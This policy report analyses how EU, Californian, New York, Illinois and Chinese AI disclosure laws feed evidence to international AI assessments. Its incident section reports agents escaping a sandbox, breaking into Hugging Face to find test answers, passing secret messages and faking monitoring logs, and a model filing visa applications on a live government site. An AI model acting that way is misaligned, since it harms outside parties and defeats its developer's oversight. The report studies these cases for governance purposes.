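# Developer transparency laws as a source of evidence for international AI assessments

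## International AI assessments and the laws that make developers disclose

International AI assessments are reports in which scientists review, for many governments, the evidence on what AI systems can do and what harm they may cause. The two main efforts are the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations created in 2025. Neither has the power to make companies disclose information, but the European Union, China and several American states have adopted rules that do require disclosure. Under these rules, AI developers publish some safety information, file other information with a regulator, and keep more in case the regulator asks for it. Nobody designed the assessments and the laws to fit together. How much of the required information an assessment can use depends partly on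 the laws and partly on the assessment's own rules of evidence.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 wanted a shared report on the science of AI safety. Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the report, according to the UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024). An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute hosts the secretariat, and Britain has agreed with the participating countries to keep providing it until they find it a long-term international home (UK government, 2025).

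Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition and had full discretion over its content. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts. Outside reviewers also comment, including 18 companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A developer can therefore read a draft and object to it without having to hand over the document that would settle the objection.

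The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short set of principles and procedures from February 2024, sets the rules of evidence. The report they govern must be a synthesis of scientific literature. Sources need not be peer-reviewed, because the field moves too fast, but they must be of high quality, and the writers must be open about which ones they used. The rules give the writers no power to demand information. They mention confidentiality once, making the openness of the process "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues". That clause protects information held by governments, but it gives companies and regulators no procedure for sharing documents with the writers in confidence.

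The rules do not explicitly forbid the writers from basing a finding on a document that readers cannot see. But the writers must be transparent about their sources and acknowledge the limits of the evidence, and the chair, who has the final say on content, would have to defend a finding that critics could not test. Such findings would therefore probably be rare. The rules may change, since they call for a review before any report after the first. The UK government's notice shows no revision to them up to July 2025, only a new list of panel members.

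The rules do admit material that companies publish about themselves, as soon as it is public, and the 2026 edition cites a lot of it. Its bibliography puts an asterisk beside every reference that a for-profit AI company published or that has a majority of authors from such a company. The references include the system cards for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a system card is the safety document that a company issues with a new model). The 2026 edition draws on evidence published before December 2025, and California's disclosure law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, so none of that evidence was available because SB 53 required it.

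### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly founded the panel through resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution provides for 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The panel covers only non-military AI. Each year it must submit one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report to the General Assembly, and it may add thematic briefs. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa. The panel first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

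The UN AI panel's task is to synthesise and analyse "existing research". It may consult outside experts informally, but no clause in its mandate lets it require information from a company or member state. The UN itself says, in UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*, that the panel is not a regulatory body and will not enforce standards.

The resolution does not address confidential material, apparently because of a failed negotiation. Oweke, who negotiated AI questions at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on a fuller set of principles, so they adopted a vague text and left the panel to write its own rules of procedure. (In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, a plenary of member states decides such rules.) If he is right, the panel could write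 a procedure for receiving documents in confidence without going back to the General Assembly.

Developers might not use it. Oweke counts four members who hold their main post at a large American technology firm, and a company will hesitate to send test data to a rival's employee, even one bound by a confidentiality agreement. Critics also want the panel to be more open. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that the panel treats developers' assessments of themselves as a weakness and then relies on developer-produced evidence, such as benchmark scores, without explaining how it corrects for the source. They want it to publish its method, its deliberations and the evidence that people submit to it. That is a fair request of a body that wants public trust, but a panel that met it in full could not accept any evidence in confidence.

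### The evidence dilemma

Developers hold much of the evidence that both assessors need. They know what data went into a model, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays undisclosed. Some of this secrecy is defensible, because companies have intellectual property to protect and openness about a model can make it easier to attack. Outsiders cannot easily redo the work, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Companies also have more capable systems in-house than any they sell. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), some disclosures are now mandatory, but even government experts still mainly receive the test data that developers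 choose to share.

Both assessors call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench an ineffective or harmful measure, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The wait also has no obvious end, because AI capabilities change faster than anyone can study their effects.

International AI assessments lack some evidence because nobody has it, and other evidence because companies have not disclosed it. Disclosure laws help mainly with the second kind. Researchers cannot yet reliably explain why a model produces a particular output, and tests before release are a poor guide to how a model behaves afterwards. A law cannot make a company disclose what it does not know, but it can require the company to give the evidence it holds to a regulator or the public. The distinction is not always clear, since a law that makes a company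 assess a risk and report the result may lead to a test that nobody would otherwise have run.

### "Trust but verify"

The reasoning behind the American state laws slightly predates them. In September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked three scholars for advice on governing AI. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), took no position on any particular bill.

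Their argument starts from the industry's lack of settled transparency norms. They find "systemic opacity" about where training data comes from, what safety practices companies follow, how they test before release and what happens afterwards. Because the companies also have most of the technical expertise, the proposal is for policymakers to set clear standards and let the companies publish information to meet them. But companies have every reason to describe themselves favourably, so the proposal also needs people who can contradict them: outside evaluators with legal protection for their testing, whistleblowers who cannot lose their jobs for speaking, and a system for reporting harm once a product is in use. The proposal calls for "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules designed partly to help policymakers learn what later rules should contain.

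*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a study that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and published in November, treats SB 53 as a practical example of this scheme. Companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies gain the means to check. The study argues that the law eases the evidence dilemma by producing evidence for future policy. Ziosi and her co-authors regard it as a first step, and think California still has to build up its capacity for evaluation and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

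This scheme is awkward for international assessors because government bodies do most of the checking, while everyone else sees mostly the company's own account, which the California report treats as insufficient by itself. A scientist in Nairobi or Geneva who cites a company's SB 53 report is trusting the company, and can verify its account only if Californian officials or outside evaluators publish what they found.

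The agreement among these documents is also slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because some of the same people worked on several of them. Bengio chairs both international assessments and reviewed a draft of the California report. Bommasani and Singer, the California report's lead writers, belonged to the writing group of the 2026 Safety Report. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the 2026 Safety Report, co-authored the Carnegie study. They may well be right, and the information gap they describe is real. But "evidence dilemma" is a term used by a fairly small group, so its appearance in several reports should not be counted as several independent findings.

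### The laws

Five sets of rules supply the mandated information:

- The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, those that can do a wide range of tasks and go into many products, have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026.
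- California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It makes the developers of the largest models publish safety documents and report certain incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It places similar duties on large developers and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.
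- Illinois SB 315 belongs to the same family, and Ziosi and her co-authors name Illinois beside New York as a state whose framework SB 53 inspired. Lawmakers in both states had been considering bills with published safety protocols and yearly outside audits by June 2025, when Bommasani and colleagues surveyed the field.
- China has required providers of recommendation algorithms that can sway public opinion to file details with the Cyberspace Administration since 1 March 2022. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, apply the filing duty to services such as chatbots and add a security assessment.

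The EU and California identify the models that matter most to them by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for language models is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations. This is just under the threshold of 10^25, above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. SB 53 applies above 10^26. Training compute is an appealing measure because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. But as Bengio and colleagues point out, it leaves out the computing a model does when it answers, and developers now get better results by letting models compute for longer at that stage.

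Trade secrecy is the usual reason for withholding information from the public. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Marking a document "confidential" does not make its contents a trade secret. Publication permanently destroys a trade secret because its value depends on others not knowing it, but the secret survives disclosure to someone who is bound to protect it. A law can therefore require a company to give a regulator information that it could not easily require the company to publish.

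### Published, filed and retained information

The information the laws require is available at one of three levels. Published information is open to anyone. Filed information goes to a regulator, which keeps some or all of it confidential. Retained information stays with the developer, which must produce it if the regulator asks. The same fact can appear at all three levels, with more detail in the filed version than in the published one, and the most detail in the retained version.

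In a hypothetical test of biological risk, a developer checks whether its new model would help a novice make a dangerous virus. It gives 60 people without training a set of laboratory planning tasks. Half of them use the model and half use only the internet. The group with the model completes 40 per cent of the tasks correctly, and the other group completes 25 per cent. The developer's experts conclude that the model helps somewhat, but not enough to warrant the developer's strictest safeguards.

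When the company releases the model in California, it publishes a transparency report. A developer in the largest class must include a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. The summary might give both percentages, or it might equally say only that the model "did not reach the threshold", because SB 53 permits a company to remove trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety. Bengio's team or the UN panel can cite either version the same day.

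If the company has signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, it also sends the AI Office a safety and security report on the model, called a Model Report. This report would probably explain how the testers chose the tasks, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance, how wide the margin of error is with 30 people in each group, and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office can use these facts to judge whether the gap between 25 and 40 per cent is meaningful, but the public doesn't have them.

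The company keeps the rest private, including the tasks, each participant's transcript and score, and perhaps an earlier trial with worse results. The AI Office can request this material under the AI Act, but until it does, it is possible that no official anywhere has seen it. Some of it should never be public, for a security reason rather than a commercial one: a list of well-made tasks about a dangerous virus is a partial guide to making the virus.

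The level can also depend on what the company does with the model. If the company keeps the model for its own researchers and never releases it, SB 53 does not require a transparency report. The company sends Cal OES a confidential summary of its assessment of the risk from that internal use, so the percentages that would have been public are on file but not published.

Assessors already rely on published information alone, which limits what they can say. Bengio and colleagues, for example, report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This important finding describes what the companies decided, but not how close the models came to giving such help. Assessing that would require details of the margins, the tasks and the failed trials.

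## Which developers, models and incidents the laws reach

A developer must produce safety information only if the law covers both the company and the model, and it must report an incident only if the law also covers that kind of event. Lawmakers deliberately set narrow limits, partly to spare smaller firms. The EU's limits differ from California's, so the same model can be subject to all of the EU's duties but none of California's.

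### Thresholds for models and developers

The AI Act has two compute thresholds. The lower one helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. In its published answers to questions about the Act, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. That is a small amount of compute by current standards, roughly what it takes to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. The test is only indicative, so a model above the threshold may not count as general-purpose if it does one narrow job, and a versatile model below it may still count.

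The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, inform the companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Only providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must also assess whether their models could cause large-scale harm, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this higher class once its training compute passes 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will, whichever comes first. The provider may argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. Citing safeguards generally doesn't help the provider's case, because the Commission assesses the risk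 the model would present without them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a compute threshold ten times higher. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish a basic transparency report, with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Only large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, must also publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and send internal-use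 summaries to Cal OES.

The second threshold is based on revenue and excludes investment. A start-up could raise several billion dollars, train one of the world's strongest models and publish no risk assessment because it has few customers yet. Revenue is measured over the preceding calendar year, so if a company's sales rise sharply in January, the extra duties don't begin until the following January.

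Amendments narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition by regulation. California therefore has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate a model. If a developer finds a way to build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the state cannot demand anything about it until the legislature changes the law.

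The other American laws resemble California's. New York's RAISE Act, as amended before taking effect, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. Illinois SB 315 is the first law in the country to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). California dropped that requirement from its own bill. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations for its safety duties.

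It is hard to say how many models pass each threshold. SB 53 does not require developers to state a model's training compute in the transparency report, so outsiders have to estimate it from other details the company reveals, such as the model's size or the number of chips. Counting models is also difficult because, as the Commission acknowledges, it may take unpublished details of the training process to tell whether a "release" is a new model.

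### How to count the compute

Both laws count compute over a model's whole development. SB 53 expressly includes fine-tuning (further training on a more specific set of examples) and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first large training run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. The model would pass the EU's threshold early in the first stage and become a frontier model partway through the second.

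In Europe the total also includes the compute a provider uses to generate synthetic data (training examples written by another model), unless the data is publicly accessible. It excludes the compute used to train the model that wrote the examples. For example, a company could take a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and use 1 × 10^24 operations to generate training examples with it, then 6 × 10^24 to train a smaller model on them. The official total for the smaller model would be 7 × 10^24, below the threshold, although many of its skills would come from a model far above it. The Commission could still designate the smaller model if it became aware of it.

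When one company modifies another's model, the Commission regards the modifier as the new provider only if the change is significant. Its rule of thumb is that a change is significant if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, this means more than 2 × 10^25. If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, which for a systemic-risk model is about 3.3 × 10^24. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a modifier is normally responsible only for its own additions, but one that modifies a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

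The Commission says that few modifications currently meet this test. SB 53 probably also covers few modifiers, because its definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing power the person has used or intends to use. A firm that uses little computing power to strip the safeguards from someone else's open model seems to fall outside both laws' main duties, even though the resulting model might be more dangerous than the original.

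### Exemptions

The EU exempts open-source developers from only some of its transparency duties. They need not give technical documentation to the AI Office or to companies that build on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models that present systemic risk. SB 53 has no exemption for open models, and its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy or modify.

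The EU's AI Act exempts research in two ways. It does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A company's internal use of a model can count as placing it on the market, at least if the company needs the model to provide a product or service to others in the EU, or if the use affects the rights of people there. A model that only helps the company's researchers design the next model might meet neither condition, and such models are among those assessors know least about.

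California's law defines a frontier model by its training, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it, so the developer must report incidents even before release. The developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys the model, and giving the model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment.

Both laws also allow some government secrecy. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. SB 53 has no such general exemption, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. These exclusions matter less to the UN panel, whose mandate covers only non-military AI, than to the International AI Safety Report.

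In the EU, a provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats all versions that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run as one model, even if the provider sells them under new names. A product launched in late 2026 may therefore still be in the transition period if it derives from a model released in early 2025. The Commission chose this rule for legal certainty, because nobody has a good way to decide how much extra training makes a new model. It admits that the transition can cover current releases.

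### Four hypothetical models

The table applies these rules to four invented models. In these examples, the released models are available in both the EU and California, and none qualifies for the EU's transition.

| Model | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, 2 × 10^26 operations, from a company with $10 billion in revenue | All systemic-risk duties, including risk assessment and serious-incident reports | All duties of a large frontier developer, including published risk summaries |
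| Open-weight Chinese model, 4 × 10^25 operations | All systemic-risk duties; the open-source relief does not apply | None, because the model is below 10^26 |
| Unreleased model, 2 × 10^26 operations, which a large frontier developer uses only for its own research | Probably none, unless the company needs it for a product or its use affects people's rights in the EU | No transparency report; internal-use summaries and incident reports |
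| Closed model, 1.5 × 10^26 operations, from a company with $200 million in revenue | All systemic-risk duties, since the test ignores revenue | Basic transparency report and incident reports, but no safety framework, risk summaries or internal-use summaries |

The two laws differ most on the open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). If its developer used 8 × 10^24 operations instead of 4 × 10^25, it would also fall outside the EU's higher class, unless the Commission designated it. The effectiveness of the European duties also depends on the Commission's ability to enforce them against a company in Hangzhou or Beijing. An assessor who relied only on evidence the laws require would learn most about the American companies that already publish the most.

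California receives some confidential information about the unreleased model, while the EU may receive none. Evidence about a strong model from a low-revenue company comes mainly through EU rules, and most of it goes to the AI Office.

### Critical safety incidents and the Hugging Face intrusion

Incident reports could tell assessors how models behave outside planned tests, but SB 53 requires them for only four kinds of event. The California Legislature defined a critical safety incident as any of the following:

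- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

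The first serious test of this definition came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and got in using stolen credentials and other methods.

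Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reports that the agents had access to Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, and that OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July. By then, Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion itself. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with OpenAI's permission and found that about 700 agents took part.

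None of the published accounts describes a death or an injury, which rules out the first and third kinds of incident even though the agents had escaped OpenAI's control. The same escape would have been reportable if someone had been hurt.

The second kind depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. During the intrusion, the agents arguably did both of the last two, but nothing suggests they caused damage anywhere near the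 $1 billion threshold.

The deception provision is much harder to rule out, because it requires no injury. Mission Local reports that METR's investigators found agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying a log that the developer uses for monitoring looks like a deceptive technique against the developer. Two further conditions must be met for the provision to apply.

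The law's exclusion for evaluations is narrower than KQED suggests when it writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute excludes an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking inside a sandbox. It later called the models' actions unintended, which makes it difficult to argue that the test was designed to produce them.

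The other condition is that the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The state has a better case on this condition. One could reasonably argue that agents cheating on a test, however alarming, did not make 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage more likely. One could also reply that several hundred agents that escape, coordinate and attack a company show exactly the abilities a catastrophe would require. SB 53 does not define how large an increase is "material" or the baseline for measuring it.

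California decided that no report was due. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The newspaper reports no reasoning from him on the deception provision. He spoke before METR's report came out in late August, when the evidence about the faked logs was not yet public. When Mission Local asked later, a Cal OES spokesperson still defended the law's limits, saying it was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

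Snow's conclusion is defensible on the published facts, but not obviously right. KQED describes the duty as covering only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* gives a similar list. Both leave out the deception provision, the one most likely to apply, so they make the question look simpler than it is.

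### Serious incidents in the EU

The EU's definition covers more kinds of harm. Article 3 of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition sets no minimum number of victims and no billion-dollar threshold.

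It is uncertain whether the Hugging Face incident meets this definition. Nobody was hurt, and a platform for sharing AI models is probably not critical infrastructure. If the agents exposed users' personal data, someone could argue that the incident infringed fundamental rights, but at the time of KQED's report it was still unclear whether they had taken any customer or partner data. "Serious harm to property" might or might not include the cost of cleaning up a compromised network.

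The Code of Practice is clearer for companies that have signed it. It sets a five-day deadline for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, and a signatory would struggle to argue that breaking into another company's production systems was not one. It is harder to say which model was responsible, because OpenAI attributed the intrusion to a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. If the unreleased model came from its own pre-training run, OpenAI could argue that it was still in development and therefore outside the Act, though that argument would not work for a released model.

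The European definition also has a gap, because it requires harm. If an agent deceived its developer but was caught before doing any damage, the deception would not count as a serious incident under Article 3, though it might be reportable in California. Reports of such near misses could be more useful than reports of harm to an assessor studying loss of control, because they would show how often safeguards nearly failed.

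### The argument over narrow scope

Supporters of narrow scope have reasonable arguments. In its findings for SB 53, the legislature said the state should track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A large company can pay specialists to assess risks and write reports, while a firm with 20 employees would have to take people off other work. The legislature also said that small firms' models might pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation might then be necessary. It encouraged frontier developers to voluntarily report incidents with their less powerful models.

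Narrow incident rules also keep an office from being overwhelmed by trivial reports. Models often misbehave during tests designed to find misbehavior. If developers had to report every attempt by a model to deceive a tester, Cal OES would receive many reports of tests that had worked as intended, and developers might run fewer difficult tests to avoid the paperwork. Ziosi and her co-authors list how to triage incident information as one of the design choices California faces early in carrying out the law.

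This argument is stronger against reporting all misbehaviour than against reporting escapes and attacks on outsiders. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who has since sued OpenAI, called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Mandatory reporting would presumably reveal more, but an emergency office could read several times that number. The state could also keep the form short, since SB 53 already asks for little more than the date, a plain description and the reason the event qualifies.

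Because of the present definition, nobody knows how common these incidents are. When KQED published its account in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed that a model had escaped containment, but the lack of disclosures from the others did not show whether their models had escaped too. Later disclosures also came from the companies themselves. In October, for example, Anthropic revealed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website when a practice form failed to load (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). An assessor who counts such incidents is partly measuring how candid each company is, so the most open company may look the most dangerous.

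Some critics think the laws are wrong to focus on frontier developers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads from device to device, and that the worm could adapt its strategy as it spread. By early 2026 people had also deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and half of the downloaded tools were for use in unconstrained environments. Matias and Zhang want independent incident reporting that covers such uses, and they are right that a reporting duty on large developers would miss most of them. But once anyone can download a model, there may be no company that sees an incident, so lowering the compute threshold would not by itself produce reports. Reports from victims and researchers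 could help. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents, but only those that meet its definition of a critical safety incident.

### Proposals to widen reporting

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring of models "under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents" (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company used "serious incidents" to mean behaviour that could get a model past an outside organisation's security and compromise its confidential data. A year earlier, a letter from OpenAI (2025) had compared state AI regulation to burdening California's aerospace industry during the Space Race.

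The request closely fits the Hugging Face intrusion because it removes any injury requirement and covers models still under evaluation. It requires developers to monitor for such conduct, but the quoted passage contains nothing about reporting it to the state. It also would not cover an agent that sabotaged only its own developer's systems. Anthropic's visa applications might fall outside it too, since a model can submit a public form without bypassing any security.

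In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to extend the reporting duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters. The recommendations, which he released on 18 November, would expand incident reporting and cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, CalMatters reports. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, which could reveal something about models they never release.

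A shorter deadline would change what a report contains. If OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 19 July, a 48-hour limit would have expired on 21 July and a 15-day limit on 3 August. METR's findings about secret messages and faked logs came weeks after both dates. A 48-hour report is useful to officials who may need to stop an attack, but an assessor would learn much more from a later, fuller one. SB 53 allows developers to amend their first reports but does not require them to. New York's law sets a 72-hour deadline. For research, a compulsory follow-up report would probably be more useful than shortening the deadline from three days to two.

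The recommendations might also change which companies the law covers. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to baseline standards for "all AI developers", while UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes them as requirements for major developers of advanced models. A bill would have to settle which developers are covered, and that could determine whether a low-revenue company with a strong model has to publish a risk assessment.

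Federal officials have also acted on AI incidents, but with less legal force. In October, Hoefer reports, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put an under secretary of war in charge of designing a disclosure process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

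California's recommendations are not binding either. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to work with the legislature to put "full incident reporting" into law. Legislators can introduce bills once they return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026. As of 4 December, the four-part definition and the 15-day deadline remained law.

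## What the laws make public, and how usable it is

California keeps its incident reports confidential, so international assessors depend on the documents developers publish. The most important are safety frameworks, in which a company explains how it will manage catastrophic risk, and transparency reports on individual models. Separate rules in the EU and California require companies to publish summaries of their training data. Companies write all of these documents about themselves, and the laws mostly let them decide how much detail to give.

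### Safety frameworks

SB 53 makes every large frontier developer publish a framework and comply with it. The California Legislature requires the framework to describe how the company approaches ten topics:

- following national standards, international standards and industry best practice
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has crossed them
- applying safeguards according to the results
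- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
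- managing the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

The statute doesn't set any threshold or define how much outside testing is enough. An assessor can therefore use a framework as evidence of what a company has promised and compare those promises with other companies'. The framework is not evidence that the company ran a particular test or that a particular model is safe.

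Even as promises, the frameworks are often loose. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so its verdict of "weak teeth" is to be expected, but anyone can check the frameworks for these gaps.

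A company may redact its framework and transparency reports to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. A marked redaction helps an assessor because it shows that a fuller version exists. However, a company that never included a figure has nothing to redact, so it does not have to explain the omission.

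### Changes that companies do not announce

An assessor who reports every year also needs to know what has changed since last year. When a company materially modifies its framework, SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The company doesn't have to list the changes or keep the old version online.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much readers miss if they rely on developers' own accounts of changes to their safety frameworks. He collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how strongly it bound the company. For each material change, he asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

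Companies had published an account for eight of the 12 pairs, and those eight contained 392 material changes. The accounts did not mention 118 of these changes. For another 134, they named the commitment or its general type without explaining how it had changed. The rate of silence is 64 per cent (252 out of 392) if both groups count, and 30 per cent if only the first does.

Zhu gives the example of a change to Google DeepMind's threshold for models that accelerate AI research. The earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an illustration. The later version refers only to substantial acceleration "from historical rates", although the announcement said that the company had "sharpened" its capability levels. An assessor could compare a measured speed-up of 1.8 times with the old threshold, but could not say whether it crosses the new one.

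On the stricter count, 70 per cent of the changes that weakened a commitment were silent, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened one. Zhu also reports that 75 per cent of traced changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, but this figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If additions count as strengthening, about 250 changes strengthened the frameworks and 230 weakened them. Some of the additions may be trivial, but the record does not show that companies are simply dismantling their frameworks.

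The study's main weakness is that Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. A language model did the first pass, and other language models checked the results. Two of these models also coded a sample of 50 items as announced, partly announced or silent changes. Their agreement with Zhu was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Their codes matched his far more often, in 94 per cent of cases, on whether the account pointed to the change at all. The 30 per cent figure is therefore more reliable than the 64 per cent one. Both figures fall, to 20 and 49 per cent respectively, when changed sections are counted instead of individual commitments.

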